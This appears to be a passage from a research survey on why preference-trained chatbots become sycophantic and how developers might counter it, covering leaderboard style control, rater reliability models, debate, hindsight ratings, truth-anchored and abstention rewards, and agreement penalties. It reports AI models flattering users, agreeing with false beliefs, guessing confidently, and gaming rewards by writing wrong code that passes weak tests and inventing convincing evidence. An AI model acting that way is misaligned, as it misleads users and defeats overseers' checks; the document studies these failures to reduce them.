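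The site reports these scores on a scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The 0.16 gap in the Great Wall example would be a lead of about 28 points.

These scores include any bias that voters share. If voters like long answers, a model that writes them will score higher on every kind of question.

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site tried to separate this effect from the quality of the answers. It added four features to the formula: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The formula becomes

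log-odds that the left model wins = s(left) − s(right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

LMSYS computes each z by dividing the difference between the two answers on one feature by their total, then normalising the result so that the features are comparable. The division makes 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The γ weights measure how much each feature sways voters, and the s scores compare the models as if their answers had the same style.

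Length had the largest weight, at 0.249. If two models are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage on the normalised length scale raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Lists had a weight of 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with more lists tend to be longer.

The table shows how some models' ranks changed when LMSYS controlled for all four features. Models can share a rank.

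| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell the most, so style had apparently made up for some of their weaknesses. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first. Its answers may have been better, or voters may have liked something that the four features don't measure, such as warmth or agreement.

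LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers and also get more of them right. Controlling for length would then remove some of the score it gained from being correct. Adding agreement with the user as a fifth feature would cause the same problem, because users are often right.

Other leaderboards have adopted similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

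### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it second (Willison, 2025). The downloadable version was different. In a statement that Willison quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, changed its policies, and added the downloadable version to the site.

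The downloadable version came 32nd, below several older models, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell only from second to fifth place with style control on. If these rankings are comparable, length and formatting explain only a small part of the gap between the versions. The rest could be due to tone, flattery, or better answers.

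The Maverick episode comes closer to a controlled comparison than the GPT-4o update does, because both versions belonged to the same model family and the same public ranked them. It is good evidence that a company can tune a model to win many more votes. It doesn't show which training method Meta used, or whether the experimental version was less accurate, since votes can't measure accuracy.

Companies can also raise their published scores by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in a passage quoted by Willison, identifies 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the site before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high by luck alone. An error of that size would be far too small to explain a fall from second place to 32nd.

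If the 27 versions really differed, choosing the highest-scoring one would be best-of-N sampling over whole models instead of answers. It would optimise for votes even if the developer never trained on them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any sizeable rise in score must come from a substantial improvement in the model. That is a fair point about luck, but on this leaderboard an improvement means that voters like the answers more.

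Small differences in rank mean little. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest. LMArena now publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each model's score.

### How developers use votes now

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the scores as part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

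These results suggest that a developer can greatly reduce sycophancy by measuring and penalising it directly. The figures from real conversations are stronger evidence, because a model can learn to do well on a particular kind of test. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the scores for training and testing. If the same one did both, the model may partly have learned what that grader misses.

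OpenAI still used votes in GPT-5. A router decides which version of the model answers each question, and OpenAI trains it on how often users prefer its responses, when they switch models, and how well the responses score on correctness. OpenAI also said it had adjusted later training so that user feedback did not have too much influence.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. When Surge AI, a training-data company, had evaluators compare the two models, the evaluators preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%, with the rest tied. Leaving out the ties, this is a reward gap of only 0.11 in favour of GPT-4o. In September 2025, by contrast, GPT-5 Chat came first in Scale AI's ranking, so a model trained to be less sycophantic can still win votes.

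Users can reasonably prefer a warmer chatbot. Their votes also reflect whether an answer is clear, relevant and pleasant to read, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. A developer who ignored votes would avoid their bias toward pleasing answers but lose this information.

Competition gives companies a reason to keep using votes. Schechner and colleagues report that in December 2025 Altman told OpenAI staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave reaching the top of LMArena as an example of the goal. By then he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback. One person who worked on GPT-4o said this training had greatly increased daily use.

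OpenAI's description of its more recent training is less specific. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before answering. It doesn't mention user votes, so it is unclear whether they still contribute to the reward. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before wider use inside the company. It also tests whether the model encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally. This problem is related to sycophancy but distinct from it, because a chatbot can foster dependence without endorsing anything false.

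## Changing who rates and what raters know

Companies can keep using people's choices but change how they collect them. They can ask someone other than the user to rate, weight raters differently, help raters find errors, or pay for honest reports. Most of these methods keep the Bradley-Terry formula and try to improve the choices it is fitted to, but those that estimate each rater's reliability also change the formula.

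### Separating the rater from the author

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Raters may like an answer that supports the user or spares the user embarrassment, even if the raters don't share the belief. Or they may favour answers that match their own beliefs, which helps the agreeing answer when they share the user's misconception.

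Shapira and colleagues call the second reason self-agreement. If it contributes much to the bias, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because then the rater always shares the user's belief. They therefore conjecture that this "author-coupled" labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labelling by independent raters.

Suppose raters who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 75% of the time, and other raters choose it 30% of the time. If prompt writers who state the belief rate the answers themselves, the agreeing answer leads by 1.10 in reward. If independent raters judge instead and one in ten holds the belief, they choose the agreeing answer only 34.5% of the time, and the correction leads by 0.64. But if six in ten hold it, the agreeing answer wins 57% of comparisons and leads by 0.28. Independent raters should therefore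 help a lot with unusual misconceptions, but much less with popular ones.

Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture, and there appears to be no later test. Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no independent raters, because even the participants who responded to imagined conflicts took the user's perspective.

Naveed and Fain found that people rated the accuracy-focused chatbot as less satisfying. Yet when people used it for feedback on their emails, the emails ended up about as good as everyone else's, according to an AI grader that didn't know which version had helped. The email writers' ratings therefore didn't track how useful the feedback was. But nobody else rated the same conversations, so people who hadn't written the emails might have disliked that chatbot just as much.

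Some companies already have labels from both users and experts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes two reward models that Meta trained, one on chatbot users' "Love" reactions and the other on expert annotators' pairwise comparisons. Meta could use both models to score the same answers, some agreeing with the user and others correcting the user. A difference in the scores would be suggestive but hard to interpret, because users reacted to single answers while the experts compared pairs.

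In a proper test, researchers would ask people a range of factual questions and have them write prompts about their answers. For each prompt that states a false belief, the researchers would prepare two responses of the same length and tone, one agreeing with the belief and one correcting it. Three people would then compare the responses: the person who wrote the prompt, a stranger who had given the same wrong answer, and a stranger who had given the right one.

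The difference between the author's ratings and the like-minded stranger's would measure the effect of having written the prompt, and the difference between the two strangers' ratings would measure self-agreement. The researchers could also show well-informed strangers the same claims after a neutral prompt. If these strangers chose the false claim more often when the user believed it than when the prompt was neutral, they would show a preference for supportive answers.

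Distinguishing a 54% win rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence would take about 2,400 independent comparisons per group. The conjecture also covers trained models. To test that part, the researchers would have to fit one reward model to authors' choices and another to randomly selected strangers' choices, then optimise the same base policy equally hard against each.

### What a new rater can't remove

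A rater who did not write the prompt may share the user's misconception or find a false answer convincing. The crowd-workers in Sharma and colleagues' study had no stake in the users' beliefs, but they still chose some persuasive false answers.

Having strangers rate the answers would also leave some preference for supportive ones, because a stranger can want a chatbot to be kind to someone else. It is unclear how strong this preference is. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 decisions from economics and the social sciences. The AI flattered people and offered more arguments for the option they already leaned towards, but participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice, and on average the advice moved them away from their initial leaning. People may want something different when they are making a decision than when they are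 describing a quarrel, as Cheng and colleagues' participants were.

Independent raters also know less about what the user needs. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, especially on specialised topics that paid annotators may not understand. For example, a programmer knows what the code was supposed to do. A model developer could ask users whether an answer met their need and ask someone else whether its claims are true, but would then have to decide how to combine the two judgments.

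### Majorities, consistency and expertise

Some of the error in people's choices is inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If ties are ignored, raters who choose their usual favourite 80% of the time would be expected to repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time.

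Majority votes reduce this kind of noise. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of choosing the correct answer, a majority of five chooses it 84% of the time. But more labels don't remove a bias that raters share, and a majority vote enlarges it. If each rater chooses the wrong answer 54% of the time, a majority of five chooses it 57% of the time. A reward model fitted to the majority votes would score the wrong answer 0.30 higher than the correct one, compared with 0.16 higher if it were fitted to individual ratings.

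Developers could also drop inconsistent raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that doing so changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters' errors therefore leaned in a particular direction instead of canceling out. The remaining raters can still be wrong, because someone who firmly holds a misconception will apply it consistently.

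Using more raters with expertise addresses the problem more directly. In the Great Wall example, 30% of raters can check the facts, and the wrong answer wins. If about 36% could check, the two answers would tie, and with any more the correct answer would win. A developer who knew which raters could check the facts might instead get the same result by giving their choices more weight.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

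Crowd-BT tries to learn these weights from the comparisons themselves. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give each rater a reliability η, the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference. If Δ is the reward gap between answers A and B, the rater chooses A with probability

P = η σ(Δ) + (1 − η) σ(−Δ).

With η = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With η = 0.5, the probability is 50% whatever the gap, so the rater's choices don't affect the scores. With η below 0.5, each choice is treated as evidence for the other answer. When two answers have equal scores, a choice moves the gap 2η − 1 times as strongly as it would in the ordinary model. For a rater with η = 0.9, the factor is 0.8. For one with η = 0.3, it is −0.4, so the gap moves in the opposite direction.

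The formula has a symmetry that matters a great deal here. Reversing every gap and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the data consist only of comparisons like the Great Wall one, where the 70% of raters who can't check choose the wrong answer 75% of the time and the 30% who can check choose it 5% of the time. Two opposite accounts then fit the choices perfectly:

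| Account | η of raters who can't check | η of raters who can check | Lead of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority is reliable | 0.78 | 0 | 2.9 |
| The checkers are reliable | 0.22 | 1 | −2.9 |

The choices alone can't settle which account is true, so the result depends on where the fitting starts. If most raters are good, Chen and colleagues recommend starting with η = 1 for everyone, then fitting the scores and the reliabilities in turn. The first fit gives the wrong answer its usual lead of 0.16. By those scores, the checkers seem to be wrong almost every time, so the model gives them η = 0 and reverses their votes. Because the model treats the other raters' shared bias as competence, the wrong answer's lead grows to 1.45 in the next fit and approaches 2.9, about 18 times its original size, as the process continues. These figures leave aside a small correction that keeps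 scores finite.

Real data would usually be less extreme because they would include easy comparisons on which both groups agree, and these would stop the model from reversing the checkers' votes. If the checkers were also more careful on easy questions, the model could estimate that they were the more reliable group, and using it would help. But their estimated reliability would still fall each time they corrected a popular misconception.

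When many raters are poor, Chen and colleagues suggest setting the starting reliabilities with a handful of "gold" items, whose answers are known. If these include misconceptions like the Great Wall one, the majority's reliability starts at 0.25 and the checkers' at 0.95, and the fit favours the correct answer. Easy gold items wouldn't help, because both groups would pass. Chen and colleagues also propose treating a pair as gold when more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree, but raters would then be judged against the most widely shared mistakes.

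Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested methods of this kind on data with known answers. Their own model multiplies the reward gap by each rater's competence, a number between −1 and 1. On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, it ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for plain Bradley-Terry. The people who collected those judgements had already removed raters who failed test questions with known answers, which left fewer unreliable ratings to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT did best, with 70.0% against 68.0%.

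The advantage was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all raters. Plain Bradley-Terry got substantially worse, while their model held up well. The spammers clicked at random, always chose the same side of the screen, or deliberately gave the wrong answer. None of them made a plausible mistake that honest raters also made, so the test doesn't cover the kind of error that causes sycophancy.

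Other models estimate how strongly each rater responds to a specified irrelevant feature, such as an answer's position on the screen. A developer could specify agreement with the user as the feature, but, as with style control on Chatbot Arena, this would also discount agreement with users who are right.

Cai and Li adapt the idea to users, who can't all judge the same items. They show each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model and assume that

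P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½),

where η is now the user's attentiveness and μ is how often fully attentive users choose the stronger model. A user who chooses it 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ = 100%. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating μ separately from a few tens of expert labels. This can identify careless users, but if the stronger model is also more sycophantic, a user who falls for agreement will look attentive.

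### Critiques and debate

A developer can point errors out to raters instead of looking for raters who can already spot them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code produced by ChatGPT. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those written by humans 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

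CriticGPT, a critic model, found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", and most of those tasks didn't involve code. But critics also report bugs that don't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a correct answer. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues trained the critic itself with RLHF, so it could learn to write critiques that merely sound convincing. The 63% figure can't rule this out, because it too measures people's preferences. The counts of bugs caught are better evidence. Critiques of code are also easier to check than critiques of most chatbot answers, since a programmer can often run the code.

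Debate gives the rater an argument for each side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used questions about long passages from QuALITY, a dataset Wen and colleagues later used too. Two models that could read the passage argued for different answers, and a judge who couldn't read it decided between them. The debaters could quote the passage, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% with neither the passage nor a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

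Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Wen and colleagues found nearly the opposite: training a model on approval made its wrong answers more convincing. The results probably differ because Wen's evaluators heard from only one model, so nobody pointed out its invented evidence. The judges in Khan's debates also had genuine quotations as a partial check on the truth, which they wouldn't have if neither side could document the disputed fact.

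Debate seems to help most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this with language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When only the debaters could read the passage a question was about, judges answered more accurately after a debate than on their own. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Neither study trained a chatbot on the judges' verdicts and then measured its sycophancy.

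### Rating after the consequences

A user who rates shopping advice straight away can judge only how good it sounds. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting ratings after the rater has seen what the advice led to. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate the consequences with a language model.

The method should work because a chatbot can influence a rater's expectations more easily than it can influence the outcome. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the rater may expect to be happy with it. The simulation doesn't rely on the chatbot's claim, so the rater learns that the television lacks 8K, and the lie no longer earns a high rating.

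Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants on 10,000 comparisons per task. A larger Llama model simulated the customer and made the comparisons, either right after the conversation or after seeing the outcome. The researchers then had 200 people use the two resulting assistants to choose products with hidden features. True utility was 0 if a person bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

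| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that people can approve of bad advice before they see its results, and that training a model on ratings made after the results are known can improve its advice. However, a language model produced the ratings used in training, and people judged only the finished assistants.

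The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. On a standard sycophancy test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.667. Hindsight ratings also depend on a simulation that includes the relevant facts, which the shopping task supplied in a table of every product's true features. Someone who wrongly believes that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon may never suffer any consequence, so even a perfect simulation might not reveal the mistake.

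### Paying for honest reports

A developer who doesn't know the right answer can't pay raters for being correct, but can pay each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser set out this method, called peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005).

Suppose 54% of raters think the wrong answer is better. A rater's own opinion is some evidence of what others think, so suppose the chance that the next rater chooses the wrong answer is 60% if this rater thinks it is better and 47% if this rater thinks the correct answer is better. The developer turns each rater's report into the matching prediction, 60% or 47%, and pays the rater the logarithm of the probability that prediction gave to the next rater's actual choice, plus a fixed amount to keep payments positive.

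A rater who sincerely prefers the wrong answer expects a score of 0.6 × ln 0.60 + 0.4 × ln 0.40 = −0.67 for saying so, and 0.6 × ln 0.47 + 0.4 × ln 0.53 = −0.71 for reporting the correct answer instead. A rater who prefers the correct answer also expects a higher score for reporting honestly, so the scheme rewards honesty even when the rater is mistaken. It also assumes that the other raters are honest, since raters who all agreed to choose the first answer could predict one another perfectly.

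This method requires the developer to know the 60% and 47% in advance. Dražen Prelec removed that requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each rater gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The scheme pays more for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than raters predicted. Under Prelec's assumptions, honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more support for it than people who don't.

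These predictions can sometimes also reveal a shared mistake. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) recommends choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 54% of raters choose the wrong answer and expect 80% to agree with them. The other 46% choose the correct answer but know the misconception is common, so they expect 65% to choose the wrong one. On average, raters predict that 73% will choose the wrong answer. Only 54% do, so the method selects the correct answer.

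It can do this because the predictions add information that ordinary comparisons lack. But it works only if the people who know the truth also know that many others don't, and only if the question is about facts. If the developer asks which answer raters prefer, a rater can know that the wall isn't visible and still honestly prefer the kinder answer.

### Working conditions

Working conditions may also affect raters' judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could make raters favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no results.

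In their illustration, a fifth of ratings come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. This raises that answer's overall win rate by 3 points. If the win rate started at 50%, the reward gap becomes 0.12, not far below the 0.16 in the Great Wall example. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce the gap.

Shared conditions would also make the data less informative than the number of raters suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, which is a different job.

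Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material. They also predict that trained models show the effect mainly on prompts about grief, abuse or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral questions. Their proposed pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tülu 3 from successive stages of training and measure features such as how early each answer validates the user.

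The pilot can check whether these measurements are reliable, but it can't show that strained raters caused any difference, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model. A direct test would need either records of what each rater had seen before each choice, which companies don't publish, or an experiment that randomly varied raters' working conditions.

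## Tying the reward to correctness

Better raters, critiques and payments all leave the reward dependent on what people believe. A developer can add outside information through truth-anchored labels, using a known answer, a test or a source to decide which response is better.

In the Great Wall example, raters choose the wrong answer 54% of the time. Suppose the developer replaces a share q of their choices with truth-anchored labels, which always mark the correction as better. The wrong answer then wins 0.54(1 − q) of comparisons, which is less than half once q exceeds 7.4%. At q = 20%, the correction's reward is 0.27 higher than the wrong answer's. A modest number of these labels can therefore reverse a slight bias on the questions that have them. On other questions, the result depends on whether the network has learned to recognise errors or only the labelled topics.

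### Known answers, tests and proof checkers

Developers can also compute a reward from a check, without fitting a reward model. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, developers run unit tests, which compare a program's output with the correct output for particular inputs. For a formal proof, a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic.

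If the developer adds 1 to the fitted reward of every correct answer, the correction about the Great Wall scores 0.84 higher than the answer that agrees with the false belief, instead of 0.16 lower. When the base policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 10 agrees less than 0.01% of the time, compared with 55% without the addition.

Shapira and colleagues argue that if this kind of reward favours wrong answers, the check is faulty, whereas the same bias in a learned reward comes from the raters. For example, when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing only the two easiest tests, it learned to write wrong programs that people accepted. A check on the final answer also rewards lucky guesses, which are more likely on multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues note that developers often remove these questions from mathematics training or turn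 them into fill-in-the-blank questions.

Training on plain questions may not stop a model from agreeing with users' false beliefs, because those questions don't contain any. A developer could add wrong hints to the questions and still reward the known answers. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes a similar attempt by Jerry Wei and colleagues, who fine-tuned four models on correct answers that didn't depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on survey questions about language research, the kind in the training data, but it didn't fall on questions about politics or philosophy.

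### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can rarely be checked against a single known answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the standard alternative. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and checks each claim against documents from a search. Researchers designed this method to evaluate finished models, and running it on every answer during training takes a lot of time and computation. Asking a language model whether a long answer is true takes less computation but is unreliable, because that model can make up facts too.

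Rewarding an answer for the share of its claims that the documents support favours very short answers. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 100%, while a detailed answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 80%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that also counts the supported claims and has a language model judge the answer's relevance.

The larger the bonus for detail, the less certain a claim has to be to be worth adding. Suppose each supported claim adds 0.1 to the share. The single safe claim then scores 1.1, and the detailed answer scores 1.6 despite its two unsupported claims. If an answer has nine claims, all supported, adding a tenth that has probability p of being supported changes the expected reward by (p − 1)/10 + 0.1p, which is positive when p is above 50%.

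The other reward in *Only Say What You Know* passes or fails the whole answer, depending on whether it contradicts the documents. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the check catches every error, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with twenty passes 36% of the time. This reward therefore encourages a model to leave out doubtful claims, which often removes useful detail too. The check also misses a false claim if none of the documents mention its subject.

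Neither reward fully addresses sycophancy. If the search returns pages that repeat the myth about the Great Wall, the check may support the wrong answer. An answer can also ignore the user's mistake and list only true facts about the view from the Moon. Every claim would pass, but the user would still believe the myth.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids some of the work during training by preparing a checklist of facts for each question beforehand. It also adds a penalty for excessive length and a reward from an ordinary preference model to keep the answers readable. That last reward can reintroduce raters' biases, especially if it is weighted heavily relative to the factual reward.

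### Why a correctness reward can favour guessing

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, guessing has an expected reward of p and saying "I don't know" has a reward of 0, so guessing is the better choice however unsure the model is. If a wrong answer instead gets −1, the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 50%.

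Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the general rule. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), answering pays only when p is greater than t. A 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9, and a 75% threshold requires a penalty of 3. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.)

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They attribute such guesses partly to how researchers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who trains or selects models by these scores rewards confident guesses, which raters also tend to like.

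One proposal is to state the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. A model could then do well at every confidence threshold by answering only when it is confident enough. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model will do better under some scoring rules and one that guesses more will do better under others.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards for training Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. Both gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the first gave −1 for an abstention and the second gave 0. They then tested the model on CRAG and three other sets of questions. The table shows the average results when the model couldn't look anything up.

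| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Abstaining scored as 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The first reward increased both correct and incorrect answers because the model stopped abstaining. The second removed most of the errors but lowered accuracy by about one point compared with the original model. The trade-off was larger when the models could consult retrieved documents. The model trained with the second reward then got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, compared with 52.2% and 47.7% for the first.

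The difference comes from the training algorithm, which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under the first reward, an abstention can never score above average. Under the second, it does so exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, so training applies the 50% threshold without the model having to state its confidence.

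Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and *a* for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability *p* of being correct is above (1 + *a*)/2. These results are for CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
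| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a reward of 0 because it gives the largest difference between right and wrong answers, but a reward of 0 trains the model to maximize that same difference. If an abstention were worth half a right answer to the user, the model in the last row would do best, with 51.6 points against 49.2. The right reward for abstaining depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

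Giving abstentions their own score addresses overconfidence more directly than sycophancy. Wei and colleagues took their training questions from a factual benchmark and did not report how the model responded when a user insisted on a wrong answer.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer can keep a learned reward and correct it for a known bias. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the optimal policy, π*, among those that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does.

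The KL divergence has one part from changing the overall share of agreeing answers and another from changing the relative probabilities of answers within the agreeing or correcting group. The second part is zero if those relative probabilities stay as they are in π*. If π* agrees too often, the first part is smallest when the share of agreeing answers falls to the base policy's share, p, and no further.

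Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer has this effect. It multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by exp(−βλ), so the share of agreeing answers becomes

p·m₁·exp(−βλ) / [p·m₁·exp(−βλ) + (1 − p)·m₀],

where m₁ and m₀ are, as before, the averages of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. This share equals p when m₁·exp(−βλ) = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀).

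If the result is negative, optimisation already reduces agreement, so no penalty is needed. In the Great Wall example, m₁ = exp(0.16β) and m₀ = 1, so a penalty of 0.16 keeps agreement at 20% for any β.

When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on β. In the earlier example with one unusually clear and tactful correction in 100, the right penalty is 0.14 at β = 1, 0.10 at β = 3 and zero at β = 5.

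Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds average sycophancy constant. Sycophancy can then rise on some prompts while it falls on others. Suppose agreeing answers lead by 0.32 on half the prompts and have no lead on the rest. At β = 10, a penalty of 0.23 keeps the average at 20%, but the model agrees 38% of the time on the first half and 2% on the second.

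The method also requires the developer to know which prompts express a false belief, so that it doesn't penalize agreement with users who are right. The penalty only keeps sycophancy from increasing. If the base policy is already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, as Yang and colleagues found in several open models, it will stay that way unless the developer uses a larger penalty.

### Detecting agreement

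Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that used a similar one. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activity. They used about 400 labelled examples. After training on their first set, the probe treated any agreement as sycophantic, so they added examples in which an answer counted as sycophantic only if both the user and the answer were wrong.

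They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward and used best-of-N, with N up to 32, to choose feedback on 300 poems. In the prompts, the user liked the poem, disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how much the user's opinion changed the tone of the feedback. As N increased, this effect grew with the original reward from UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, but shrank with the corrected reward.

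The result supports the basic idea, but the test was narrow. There is no correct opinion of a poem, so the test couldn't measure whether the corrected reward produced more accurate answers. Papadatos and Freedman left the study of trade-offs with overall performance for later work. They did no reinforcement learning, and best-of-32 sampling moves a model only a short way from its base policy, with a KL divergence of at most about 2.5. They warn that other researchers have found such probes brittle.

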